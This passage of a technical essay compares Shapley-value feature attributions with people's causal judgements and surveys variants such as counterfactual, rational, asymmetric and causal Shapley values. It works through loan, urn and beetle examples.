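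The two methods also scale a ball's average effect differently in those rounds. The Shapley value compares the coloured ball that Alice drew with a random draw from the same box. Because that draw might also be coloured, the average effect is multiplied by $1-p$. When either ball is enough, the average effects over all values of $s$ are 0.30 for green and 0.45 for blue. Multiplying them by $1-p$, which is 0.9 for green and 0.6 for blue, gives 0.27 in both cases. The effect size model multiplies by the ratio of standard deviations instead, which favours the blue ball in this game.

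The Shapley values also have to add up to the difference between a certain win and the average chance of winning, which is 0.96 when both balls are needed and 0.54 when either is enough. The effect sizes have no such constraint. At $s=0$ they add up to 0.86 and 1.24, and these totals have no particular meaning. However, Quillien also tested a version of the model that rescales the two scores so that they add up to 1. It fitted the ratings significantly better than the original when either ball was enough, and marginally better when both were needed. This is some evidence that people give one cause less credit when they give another more, although participants in that experiment rated only one of the two draws.

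### Shapley values for the other games

The same calculation can be done for the games with three or four urns, for which Quillien and Lucas report average ratings. Ratings and Shapley values are on different scales, so only their order within each round can be compared.

| Round | Successful draw | Average rating | Shapley value, population |
|---|---|---|---|
| four urns, all coloured | 10% urns | 6.45 | 0.39 |
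| | 90% urns | 5.35 | 0.04 |
| three urns, all coloured | 5% urn | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| | 50% urn | 6.52 | 0.23 |
| | 95% urn | 5.12 | 0.02 |
| three urns, 95% urn fails | 5% urn | 7.65 | 0.56 |
| | 50% urn | 6.36 | 0.33 |
| orange and purple, all coloured | orange | 7.44 | 0.048 |
| | purple, 90% urn | 6.17 | 0.046 |
| | purple, 5% urn | 4.11 | 0.046 |
| orange and purple, 90% urn fails | orange | 6.95 | 0.04 |
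| | purple, 5% urn | 7.57 | 0.51 |

The Shapley values give the same order as people's ratings in three of the five rounds, including the four-urn game, where the necessity-sufficiency model gets the order wrong. In the round with three coloured balls from three urns, the Shapley values put the 5% draw narrowly ahead of the 50% draw, but people put the 50% draw first. In the orange-and-purple round where every draw succeeded, the two purple balls get equal Shapley values because either could replace the other, but people rated the more likely one two points higher.

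Shapley values can come fairly close to human judgements if the reference is a population in which events have realistic probabilities. The largest disagreements arise when one cause can substitute for another. Five rounds are too few to show how often these disagreements would matter in practice, and real features are rarely as independent as draws from separate urns.

Rules are another source of disagreement between people's judgements and Shapley values, because a dataset records what people do, not what they are allowed to do. Icard and Knobe describe a version of the pen story in which assistants may take pens but never do, while professors may not take them but always do. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the shortage and the assistant did not. If the reference population follows those habits, the Shapley values give the assistant all the credit, since the professor's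 behaviour matches the reference. The professor would get all the credit if the reference were a day on which the assistant took a pen and the professor obeyed the rule. Someone who wants attributions to reflect rules therefore has to build those rules into the reference.

### Combinations as causes

Shapley values give each feature one number, but people also treat combinations as causes, as when someone blames a stomach ache on a whole plate of desserts. *Plural causes* reports two experiments on whether people judge such combinations by adding up or averaging their parts.

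The first experiment used the three urns with 5%, 50% and 95% chances of a coloured ball. The player drew three coloured balls and needed only two to win. The 356 participants rated each draw and each pair of draws. They rated the 50% and 95% draws as a pair clearly higher than the 50% and 5% draws, although their ratings of the 5% and 95% draws alone did not differ significantly. If they had combined their ratings of single draws, they would have rated the two pairs about equally. People usually win this game by getting coloured balls from the 50% and 95% urns, and participants seem to have judged that pair as a unit.

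If we add up the Shapley values in the table for each pair, the pair that people rated highest, the 50% and 95% draws, gets the lowest total, 0.25. The 5% and 95% draws total 0.27, and the 5% and 50% draws total 0.48. Treating each pair as one feature and recalculating gives the same order.

In the second experiment, players could win by drawing two purple balls or two orange ones. When all four draws succeeded, the 311 participants gave an average rating of 7.02 to pairs of one colour and 4.90 to mixed pairs. In another round, the player drew both purple balls but only one orange ball. All but 51 participants gave the purple pair the highest possible rating, and more than half gave the single orange ball the lowest.

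These experiments also provide evidence that people sometimes prefer fuller explanations. In the first, people generally rated pairs above single draws, especially if they rated the pairs first. They may have preferred pairs because a pair describes what happened more completely. But in rounds the player won in the second experiment, adding a ball to a complete pair lowered its rating. People seem to like another cause when it helps complete a way of winning, and dislike it when it doesn't.

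Participants judged losses differently. When the player drew no coloured balls and lost, they rated sets of three failed draws above pairs (7.37 versus 6.25), although two failed draws could explain the loss. The effect size model's predictions had a correlation of −0.38 with the average ratings in this round. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the model included the assumption that people usually think of a loss as a round with no coloured balls. The rules don't define a loss this way, but the assumption resembles how "the boys didn't do their homework" normally means that none of them did. Shapley values have no such asymmetry between wins and losses, because relabelling a win as a loss only changes their signs.

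Participants' preference for fuller explanations weakens the case for always reporting just one or two causes. It does less to support the Shapley value, because they preferred combinations of causes that work together, which a list of separate shares does not identify.

### Where the psychological models fail

All these games have simple rules and known chances. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, 2026) tested people on causes more like everyday ones, which often work through other causes and do not always produce their effects. They told 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. The students then judged which hormones were responsible for the presence or absence of D in particular mice.

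The effect size model with Quillien and Lucas's sampling rule predicted the average judgements well, with a correlation of about 0.95. Rehder and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each student, and the average was 0.73. The model got some cases wrong. When a mouse had all four hormones, the students gave the hormones more credit than the model predicted, especially A, which acts on D only through B. A new model that explains the judgements by a limited number of mental samples did about as well and made similar mistakes.

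The students also differed in how much they took account of what had actually happened. The median value of $s$ was about 0.26, but a few students had values above 0.75 and others had values close to 0. For about a fifth of them, the best model did not use the actual case. The best-fitting value has also varied widely between experiments. It was 0.73 for Quillien and Lucas, and 0.89 and 0.21 in the two experiments on combinations.

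This variation gives defenders of the Shapley value a new argument. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every value of $s$, which is a reasonable compromise if nobody knows which one suits a particular reader. I find this more persuasive than the appeal to coalitions formed at random, because it concerns a real uncertainty about readers. But it justifies only the weights, and not the comparison with a random draw from the population, which makes the two balls equal when either is enough to win.

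### Direct comparisons with Shapley values

A few studies have compared Shapley values directly with people's answers. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked people to assign credit in two small problems. In one, 30 people explained a sickness score of 2 for a patient with a fever and a cough. The score would have been 5 with only one of the symptoms and 0 with neither. In the other, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men whose pay depended on the highest quiz score among them. The men got five, four and no questions right.

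The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and $3, $2 and $0 for the three men. Either of the first two men could have earned $4 alone, so they share that amount equally, and the better of them also gets the remaining dollar. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answers with SHAP and two other attribution methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. SHAP matched these answers much more closely than the other methods did.

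Two later studies used decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 people saw a tree that estimated the risk of a disease from fever and cough. They could assign any numbers to the two symptoms, and the most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. Some participants gave more to the symptom that the tree checked first, and fewer gave more to the other. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) extended the test to four small trees, each with two yes-or-no features. Answers from 33 people produced twelve consensus allocations, and the methods based on Shapley values matched all twelve.

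These results show that many people find the Shapley division natural when they have to share out credit. They are weaker evidence about explanation, because the task already assumes that each feature should get a number. An employee who thinks it fair to split a bonus equally may still name one colleague when someone asks why the project succeeded. Woodward notes that different wordings can prompt different kinds of causal judgement. Agreement with the most common answer is also weak evidence about the people who answered differently. A tree with two features is too simple to include most of the contrasts that Kumar and colleagues worry about.

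In research on group responsibility, too, a method for dividing blame may not match how people judge it. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes using the Shapley value to share a group's blame among its members, on the assumption that all of the blame must go to someone. This proposal is not a finding about how people apportion blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cautions that the Shapley value may assign more blame to those who contribute more to a task, which may not fit people's intuitions about working together.

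Miller describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado measured people's intuitions about responsibility. Each member of a team counted the triangles in an image, and the team won or lost depending on the combined accuracy of their counts. Participants then rated how responsible each player was for the result. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, whose degrees of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total, predicted the ratings better than either a simple but-for test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right answer. The experiment did not test the Shapley value.

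I found no experiment that compares Shapley values with people's ratings of separate causes while varying how likely those causes were. A first experiment could use Joe's game. When either ball is enough, making green balls more common should lower the green ball's Shapley value and raise its human rating, and even a small study could be enough to detect this difference.

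## Shapley values restricted to chosen contrasts

If people care about only some contrasts, researchers can keep the additive split but control which contrasts go into it. They have tried this by choosing the references, the orderings, or the output that the Shapley values explain. Each choice removes some of the averaging that Kumar and colleagues object to.

### Nearby cases with the other decision

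Applicants refused by a model often want to know why it accepted similar people but not them. A comparison with the whole training set doesn't tell them, so Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) proposed Counterfactual SHAP in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*. The method's references are counterfactual explanations, nearby inputs that would have received a different decision. Their experiments used the 100 closest training cases for which the model predicted the other decision.

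Suppose the bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 20%. In the two-feature loan model, these are the people with both a missed payment and high debt. The nearest accepted applicants have only one of these problems. If half the references have only a missed payment and half have only high debt, the attributions are the 15 and 12.5 points calculated earlier.

The order in which features join makes no difference here, because each reference differs from the applicant in only one feature. Nearby references also reduce the averaging over orderings in models with more features. If a reference matches the applicant on 17 of 20 features, each of the other three has at most 4 distinct contrasts instead of 524,288, and each one's but-for contrast has a third of the weight instead of a twentieth. The reduction is usually smaller, because features such as income rarely match exactly. The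 Shapley value also still averages over the 100 references.

Counterfactual SHAP therefore weakens the objection's second premise, that the averaging follows a fixed rule regardless of who asks. The weights on coalitions are still fixed, but the references now depend on the case. An algorithm, not the applicant, picks the references by finding the nearest cases under a distance measure the developer chose.

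Because an attribution doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature, Albini and colleagues also report a direction for each feature, from the applicant's value towards the average among the references. To test the method, they simulated people who took the few features that counted most against them and moved these in the suggested directions until the decision changed. They measured the effort required by how far the features moved, in percentiles of the training data.

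The test used up to 4,000 unfavourable predictions from each of three datasets, on home-equity credit, Lending Club loans and wine quality. The other versions of SHAP took their references from the whole training set, from all cases with the other label, or from all cases with the other predicted decision. In all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to an easier change than each other version more often than it led to a harder one. This advantage tended to grow when the simulated people could change more features.

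These results depend on the assumption that real people would act like the simulated ones. Counterfactual SHAP also had an advantage in the comparison because its directions were specific to each case. The other methods used one direction per feature for everybody, based on correlations in the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better directions rather than better attributions.

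Kumar and colleagues had already argued that Shapley values aren't advice, even when the reference is desirable, because the effect of changing one feature to its reference value is only one of the contributions averaged. If the reference applicant has neither problem, the missed payment is assigned 20 points, although clearing it would lower the risk by 30. This criticism is weaker for close references, since they leave fewer contrasts to average.

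*Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (2022) goes further and uses a single comparison. The Shapley values divide the difference in prediction between the original image and its counterfactual among attributes of the face, such as hair and makeup. This removes the average over references but still averages over the orderings of the attributes.

### Letting the person asking choose the references

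Watson lets the person who wants the explanation choose the references by specifying which outcomes to compare with, which features to hold fixed and how the others may vary. Watson calls the cases that meet these conditions a relevant subspace. Rational Shapley values are ordinary Shapley values computed with these cases as the references.

In one example, an imaginary loan applicant named Ruth has a predicted chance of success of 0.73, just below the bank's threshold of 0.74. The average applicant has a chance of 0.70, so comparing Ruth with everyone explains why she did slightly better than average. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The length of her loan, about double their average, then counts clearly against her, which suggests that she could ask for a shorter loan.

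People could propose many such groups, so Watson uses decision theory to choose among them. The person will use the explanation to choose an action $a$, and the result depends on an unknown state of the world $h$. She assigns a utility $u(a,h)$ to each combination, and the attributions $\phi(z)$ that she gets with references $z$ affect how probable she thinks each state is. The reward from those references is the expected utility of her best action:

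$$r(z)=\max_a\sum_h p(h\mid\phi(z))\,u(a,h).$$

The algorithm calculates this reward first for ordinary Shapley values and then for each non-empty group of references the user proposed, and returns the attributions with the highest reward. Users who cannot put numbers on their utilities can rank the explanations instead. Albini and colleagues say that the framework, by design, gives no concrete guidance on which groups to propose or how to turn the attributions into actions.

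Watson also proves a uniqueness theorem. If the relevant subspace has any members, rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy the usual axioms together with "rationality", which requires that no other references would give a higher expected reward. The usual axioms already single out the Shapley value once the references are fixed, so the theorem's new part is about choosing the references. For this part, the proof assumes that if other references gave a higher reward, the user must have specified the relevant subspace wrongly. That assumption comes close to defining the relevant subspace as the one with the highest reward. It also leaves open what happens if two groups of references tie for the highest reward.

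The reward itself is a questionable guide, because it can favour the most encouraging explanation over the most accurate one. Watson imagines a young Black defendant with one earlier offence, in the highest risk group of the COMPAS program, who is deciding whether to sue its makers. Suing is worth 5 to him if the program is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. Suing therefore has an expected utility of 2 if he thinks the probability of bias is 50%, and 3.8 if he thinks it is 80%. Watson prefers the rational Shapley values because they make bias look more probable and so raise the expected reward. But references that raised the defendant's confidence for a bad reason would earn the same reward.

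Watson anticipates the charge of confirmation bias and gives three answers. Sometimes no case meets the user's conditions, which is informative. If only a few do, the estimates are unstable, and proper statistical tests should reveal this. People should also state their choices openly so that others can dispute them. These safeguards are sensible, but they have to come from outside the reward criterion.

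### Two identical patients with different attributions

Watson also imagines two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, whose ten recorded features are identical. A model trained on data from 442 patients predicts that the disease will progress badly in both. Bert can't imagine life without bread and pasta, so he would rather eat less fat. Ernie eats meat at every meal and would rather give up carbohydrates. Watson assumes that a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight and that a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure.

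Their preferences lead to different references and therefore to different attributions:

| Patient | Body mass index | Blood pressure | Sum over all ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert | 94.9 | 29.2 | 146.1 |
| Ernie | 42.6 | 66.9 | 129.0 |

Bert's largest attribution is for body mass index and Ernie's is for blood pressure, so each man's explanation points towards the diet he prefers. Ordinary Shapley values would give both men the same attributions.

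The two men have the same prediction, so the difference between their sums must come from their references. Bert's have an average prediction about 17 points lower than Ernie's. Because the model is linear, a given fall in body mass index would lower both men's predictions by the same amount. The attributions therefore do not show that weight matters more for Bert's health than for Ernie's. Each man's preferences give him a reason to ask about a particular contrast, but they have no bearing on which diet would work better.

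Rational Shapley values directly address the third premise, that people find only some contrasts meaningful, because the person asking chooses which cases to include. The method still averages over the chosen cases and over orderings.

### Whether many counterfactuals need an average

Watson uses Shapley values to address a weakness of counterfactual explanations, but his reasoning can also serve as an answer to Kumar and colleagues' objection. A person may have hundreds of relevant counterfactuals, too many to consider one by one. In the COMPAS example, 356 lower-risk defendants met the conditions. Watson argues that such a large group explains nothing by itself and that Shapley values are "uniquely well-suited" to summarising how its members differ from the defendant.

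The two arguments are partly about different averages. Kumar and colleagues object to averaging over coalitions, while Watson mainly argues for averaging over reference cases. One can average over reference cases without averaging over coalitions, for example by calculating each feature's but-for contrast against all 356 defendants and reporting the average. This would also be a short list with one number per feature, but the numbers would not generally add up to the difference in predictions. Watson shows that people need some summary of a large group, but not that the summary has to be an additive split.

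An average over references can also hide opposite effects, as it did for the hour of the day in the bike-rental model. Choosing a narrower group of references makes this less likely because its members are more alike. This is an advantage of Watson's method over ordinary SHAP, but the user still needs to check how much the attributions vary within the group.

### Weighting the orderings unequally

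Another way to restrict the contrasts is to give some orderings more weight than others. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, examined how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the choice of a rule. One family of rules in this work, now known as random-order values, replaces the equal weights with any weights $w(\pi)$ that are not negative and add up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\big[v(S_{i,\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(S_{i,\pi})\big].$$

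The contributions in any single ordering add up to the whole difference, so their weighted averages across orderings do too. Dummy features still get nothing, and additivity still holds, but unequal weights can break symmetry. In the two-feature loan example, the missed payment gets 30 points and the debt gets 5 if debt always joins first. In the reverse order, the missed payment gets 10 and the debt gets 25. The 20 points that the features produce only together go to whichever joins second.

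Random-order values show that the second premise doesn't follow from wanting an additive split. If we put all the weight on one ordering, each feature's share is a single contrast rather than an average. But we can't choose these contrasts separately for each feature. An applicant who wants the but-for contrast for her missed payment, 30 points, has to accept 5 points for her debt, which is the debt's effect on an otherwise clean record. If she used the but-for contrast for both, the shares would add up to 55 points instead of 35.

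### Using causes to choose the orderings

Users should have a reason to prefer one ordering to another. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) suggest basing the choice on causal knowledge. If one feature causes another, users can allow only the orderings in which the cause joins first. The cause then gets credit for what it reveals on its own, and its effect gets credit only for what it adds. Users more interested in immediate causes can require the reverse order.

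They tried the first option on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race had to join before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. This leaves 967,680 orderings, or one in 495 of all possible orderings, so the method still averages over a great many. Averaged over the test cases, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, probably because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

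A second experiment shows more clearly why someone might exclude certain orderings. Frye and colleagues created data on imaginary college admissions. In one version, men had a higher admission rate only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were nonzero in both versions. When department had to join before gender, the asymmetric value for gender vanished in the first version but not in the second. An auditor who considers the choice of department a fair influence would want to know whether gender matters once the department is known, and orderings in which gender comes first don't help answer that.

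Some data have a natural order. For recordings of brain activity, Frye and colleagues added the measurements in time order, which left only one ordering. Each measurement's credit was then how much it improved the model's accuracy beyond the earlier ones. The first 25 of the 178 measurements received almost all of the credit, whereas ordinary Shapley values spread it over the whole recording.

Causal orderings can also help with duplicated features. Kumar and colleagues write that if a feature is known to be a causal descendant of the one it copies, the copy gets nothing and the other attributions stay as they were. The second part requires suitable weights. Suppose the bank records the debt twice and gives equal weight to the three orderings in which the original joins before the copy. The copy gets nothing, but the missed payment gets 23.3 points instead of 20 because it joins after the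 debt in two of the three orderings. To restore the original figures of 20 and 15, the bank has to give half of the weight to the ordering in which the missed payment joins first.

### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses causal knowledge to fill in absent features, without restricting the orderings. It draws these features from the distribution that would result from setting the present ones to their actual values, a method called interventional filling.

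The loan model can show how the methods differ. Suppose that of every ten applicants, four have neither problem, one has only a missed payment, two have only high debt and three have both. High debt causes some of the missed payments, and nothing else links the two. The average predicted risk is 17.5%, so an applicant with both problems is 22.5 points above it:

| Method | Missed payment | High debt |
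|---|---|---|
| marginal filling, all orderings | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| conditional filling, all orderings | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| conditional filling, debt first (asymmetric) | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| interventional filling, all orderings (causal) | 11.0 | 11.5 |

In the asymmetric version, debt always joins first. Of the applicants with high debt, 60% have also missed a payment, so the average risk rises from 17.5% to 28% and debt gets 10.5 points. The causal version averages this with the other ordering. Making someone miss a payment would not change their debt, so the average risk is 27.5% when only the missed payment is present. High debt then adds 12.5 points, raising the risk to 40%. Debt therefore gets 11.5 points in the causal version, the average of 10.5 and 12.5.

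Heskes and colleagues also divide each attribution into a direct and an indirect part. Of the debt's 11.5 points, 8.5 come from the model's use of debt and 3 come from debt making missed payments more likely. The direct part matches the marginal attribution in this example, so causal Shapley values move 3 points from the missed payment to the debt that helped to cause it.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the same point with bike rentals in Washington, D.C., on an October day and a December day that were both about 13 degrees. Marginal Shapley values explained the two days in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season. Causal values gave credit to both temperature and season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December.

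They argue that this resembles how people judge causes, but note that people may prefer to credit the first cause in a chain of events, which would favour the asymmetric method. They tested neither idea on people and call for user studies.

Causal Shapley values mainly strengthen the first premise, because each contribution can now represent what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. They don't strengthen the second, because all orderings keep their equal weights, including those that put an effect before its cause.

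### Dependence on prior knowledge

Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that asymmetric Shapley values are so sensitive to what users already know about the features. Heskes and colleagues give an example in which a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If a user declares that the first feature comes causally before the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even though the causal link has no strength and the data and model are unchanged. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each, because setting one feature has no effect on the other.

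Frye and colleagues accept that mistaken causal assumptions would cancel the benefits of their method, and they advise users to have an expert check those assumptions. They regard this risk as a trade-off for flexibility, not a flaw. Watson's view that the right explanation always depends on who is asking and why supports a broader reply. If Watson is right, ordinary SHAP doesn't avoid the problem, because it also makes choices when it gives equal weight to all orderings and, usually, compares the case with the average of a dataset.

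This reply is partly persuasive, but some kinds of dependence are worse than others. A causal claim can be true or false, so others can check it. The outcome chosen for comparison only has to match what the person wants to know. An ordering chosen without a causal or practical reason is harder to defend, and a bank could use that choice to report anything from 10 to 30 points for the missed payment. The applicant can reasonably choose her own question, but a bank that chooses for her regains the discretion that a fixed average was meant to remove.

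Users of these methods must make such choices explicitly. *shapr* (2025) describes R and Python software that calculates asymmetric and causal Shapley values. Users supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal values, they must also state which groups of features are confounded, meaning that an outside cause influences several features in the group.

### One class rather than another

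Many models choose among several classes, and people may want to know why a model chose class P rather than class Q. The simplest approach is to explain the difference between the two classes' scores. Because the Shapley value is linear, the answer is the difference between the Shapley values for the separate scores:

$$\phi_i(f_P-f_Q)=\phi_i(f_P)-\phi_i(f_Q).$$

Suppose a bank's model can approve an applicant, refer her to a loan officer or refuse her. It refuses her, and she asks why it didn't refer her instead:

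| Feature | Share of refusal score | Share of referral score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 12 | −6 | 18 |
| high debt | 20 | 14 | 6 |

High debt contributes more to the refusal score than the missed payment does, but it raises the referral score by almost the same amount. The missed payment is the main reason for refusal rather than referral.

*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (Rathi, 2019) answers such questions in two parts. The answer to "Why P?" lists the features with positive Shapley values for P, and the answer to "Why not Q?" lists those with negative values for Q. In the loan example, the first answer would name high debt as the main reason, although debt does little to separate refusal from referral. Subtracting one set of Shapley values from the other avoids this.

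In this approach, the person asking supplies the foil by naming the other class. This brings the contributions closer to her question, but they are still averaged over orderings and references. They also contrast her with the reference applicant. Subtracting the referral score from the refusal score gives a result 24 points higher for her than for the reference applicant, so the shares in the last column add up to 24. If the reference applicant's refusal score is 10 points below the referral score, hers is 14 points above it. If the model would also refuse the reference applicant, the shares could add up to zero even though her refusal score is well above her referral score.

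*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also explains the difference between two class scores, but without Shapley values. It divides the difference among concepts that an algorithm extracts from the model. It uses integrated gradients, which move all the concepts together from the reference to the actual case, so there are no orderings to average over. The sign of a concept's share shows which of the two classes it favours.

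### How often a feature changes the predicted class

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, keep more information about each contrast by measuring how often a feature changes the predicted class, and from which class to which. They cite Kumar and colleagues' criticism as one reason for this approach.

In the simplest case, with two classes, the method treats a predicted fraud risk of 10% as a 10% chance that the model labels the customer a fraudster. It draws a random number between 0 and 100 and applies the label if the number is below the predicted risk. It uses the same number before and after a feature joins a coalition, and records whether the label changes. It then averages the chances of each kind of change over all coalitions, with the usual Shapley weights.

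For the customer who moved house, each new address raised or lowered the fraud risk by 10 points, depending on which address changed first, so its Shapley value was 0. Its distributional value gives a 5% chance of adding the fraud label and a 5% chance of removing it. The difference between these chances is the Shapley value, and their sum, 10%, shows that the address matters. The method adds nothing new for the loan applicant, because the missed payment only ever raises the risk. It has a 20% chance of changing the label to "default" and no chance of changing it back.

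The cancellation can change how features are ranked in practice. Franceschi and colleagues trained a model to recognise three species of iris and ranked each flower's features by their overall chance of changing the predicted species. For about 80% of the flowers, this ranking differed from the ranking by size of Shapley value. In around a third of these cases, the two rankings had different features at the top.

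With more than two classes, the method reports a separate probability for each possible change. Franceschi and colleagues used this to compare the jobs two language models predicted for men and for women. In GPT-2, replacing a male subject with a female one had a 29% chance of changing the prediction from "pilot" to "nurse". In the larger GPT-2 XL, the most likely change was from "lawyer" to "nurse", at 7%. These figures are much closer to an answer to "why P rather than Q?" than Shapley values for each job would be.

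However, the model's outputs don't fully determine these probabilities. For example, an applicant's debt might change the chances of approval, referral and refusal from 30%, 40% and 30% to 20%, 40% and 40%. As before, we can lay the three outcomes along a scale from 0 to 100 and use one random number for both predictions. If the order is approval, refusal, referral, then 10% of the draws change from approval to refusal. If the order is approval, referral, refusal, then 10% change from approval to referral and another 10% from referral to refusal. Both orders reproduce the model's probabilities. The way the random numbers are shared can therefore affect the result, although Franceschi and colleagues, who use a different standard method, state that the choice makes no difference. An applicant who asks how often her debt turned an approval into a refusal could get an answer of 10% or 0%.

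## Summaries built from minimal explanations

Distributional values count changes of decision instead of adding up amounts of risk. A simpler summary lists the sets of features the decision depended on. This requires no averaging, and several scores other than the Shapley value are based on the list.

### Two families of minimal sets

A minimal contrastive explanation is a set of features that can alter the decision if all of them change, but not if only some of them do. The warm beetle with mutations M1 and M2 has two such sets, {warmth} and {M1, M2}. It would have normal wings if it were cool or if it lacked both mutations, but losing only one mutation would make no difference. The set {warmth, M1} isn't minimal, because changing warmth alone is enough. A minimal set doesn't have to be the smallest one available, so {M1, M2} counts even though {warmth} has fewer features.

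A minimal sufficient set, or abductive explanation, is a set of features that guarantees the decision if they keep their actual values, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. For the beetle, these sets are {warmth, M1} and {warmth, M2}.

The minimal sufficient sets and the contrastive explanations determine each other. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it had none from one of them, we could hold the set fixed and still alter the decision by changing that explanation's features. Any set that contains at least one feature from each is also sufficient, because the features left free don't include a complete contrastive explanation. To find the beetle's minimal sufficient sets, we therefore take warmth from {warmth} and either M1 or M2 from {M1, M2}. The same procedure turns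 the minimal sufficient sets back into the contrastive explanations. So a feature that appears in one of the minimal sufficient sets also appears in one of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Researchers call such a feature relevant to the decision and all other features irrelevant.

These definitions need no reference, because a changed feature can take any of its possible values. But they don't account for how likely those values are or how far the output moves. If the bank refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 20%, the applicant with both problems has two minimal contrastive explanations, {missed payment} and {high debt}. The list doesn't show that clearing the missed payment would lower her risk to 10%, while clearing the debt would lower it only to 15%.

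We can find one minimal sufficient set by starting with all the features and trying to release them one at a time, keeping only those whose release would make another decision possible. As *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out, the number of checks is proportional to the number of features, whereas computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every coalition. Each check can still be difficult, because it covers all possible values of the released features. The result can also depend on the order of release: releasing M1 first leaves {warmth, M2}, while releasing M2 first leaves {warmth, M1}.

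### Turning the sets into scores

A single minimal set can leave out a lot. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, describe a lender that accepts anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, anyone with a credit score above 700 and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three minimal sufficient sets: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. If the lender shows him only the first, he can't tell that his credit score mattered. Biradar and colleagues therefore combine all the sets into one score per feature, in three ways:

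- The Holler-Packel index is the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature.
- The Deegan-Packel index gives each set one point, divides it equally among the set's members and adds up each feature's points.
- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that contains the feature.

The first two come from the study of voting power and the third from Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. The table below applies them to the usual beetle and to one that also carries M3, which produces long wings at any temperature. The second beetle's minimal sufficient sets are {M3}, {warmth, M1} and {warmth, M2}. The Deegan-Packel scores are divided by the number of sets so that they add up to 1.

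| Score | Usual beetle: warmth | Usual beetle: M1, M2 | With M3: M3 | With M3: warmth | With M3: M1, M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 1 each | 1 | 2 | 1 each |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 each |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 each | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 each |

The Holler-Packel index doesn't depend on the size of the sets, so it ranks warmth above M3 even though M3 is sufficient on its own. The responsibility index doesn't depend on how many sets a feature belongs to, so it gives warmth and the mutations the same score in the usual beetle. The Deegan-Packel index depends on both, and here warmth's two half-points tie with M3's single point. The Shapley value also counts sets that aren't minimal, since it credits a feature for every coalition that the feature makes sufficient.

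When M3 is present, the top feature is M3, warmth or a tie between them, depending on the index. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, advises users to try a second index before committing to one. If the top feature changes, they should find out what each index measures before using either.

The Deegan-Packel index has one clear advantage over the Shapley value in the beetle example. As the number of interchangeable mutations rises from one to nine, warmth's Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 9/10, but its Deegan-Packel score stays at 1/2 because warmth gets half a point from every set, however many there are.

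The scores can also depend on which family of sets they are computed from. Chockler and Halpern's measure gave warmth 1 and each mutation 1/2, but the responsibility index gives all three 1/2 because it uses sufficient sets. Applying the index's formula to the contrastive sets {warmth} and {M1, M2} gives the same scores as Chockler and Halpern's measure. The contrastive sets are therefore the better choice for emphasising necessary causes.

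### What the axioms allow

Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their three indices is the only one with certain properties. All three treat features symmetrically and give irrelevant features zero. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy a monotonicity condition, under which a feature's score can't fall if it keeps all its minimal sets, even if it gains more, and must stay the same if its sets do. These two indices differ in their required totals. Deegan-Packel scores, before any division, add up to the number of minimal sets, while Holler-Packel scores add up to the number of memberships in those sets. The responsibility index depends on the size of a feature's smallest minimal set, and a further condition limits how much the score can grow when several features are merged into one.

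They also prove that scores cannot always add up to 1 if they satisfy symmetry and this monotonicity and give irrelevant features zero. For example, one bank refuses everyone with a missed payment and ignores debt. For an applicant with both problems, the only minimal sufficient set is {missed payment}. Debt is irrelevant and scores 0, so the missed payment must score 1 for the total to be 1. Another bank refuses everyone who has either problem. The minimal sufficient sets are now {missed payment} and {high debt}, and by symmetry each feature must score 1/2 for the total to be 1. But the missed payment belongs to the same set as before, so monotonicity requires its score to stay at 1.

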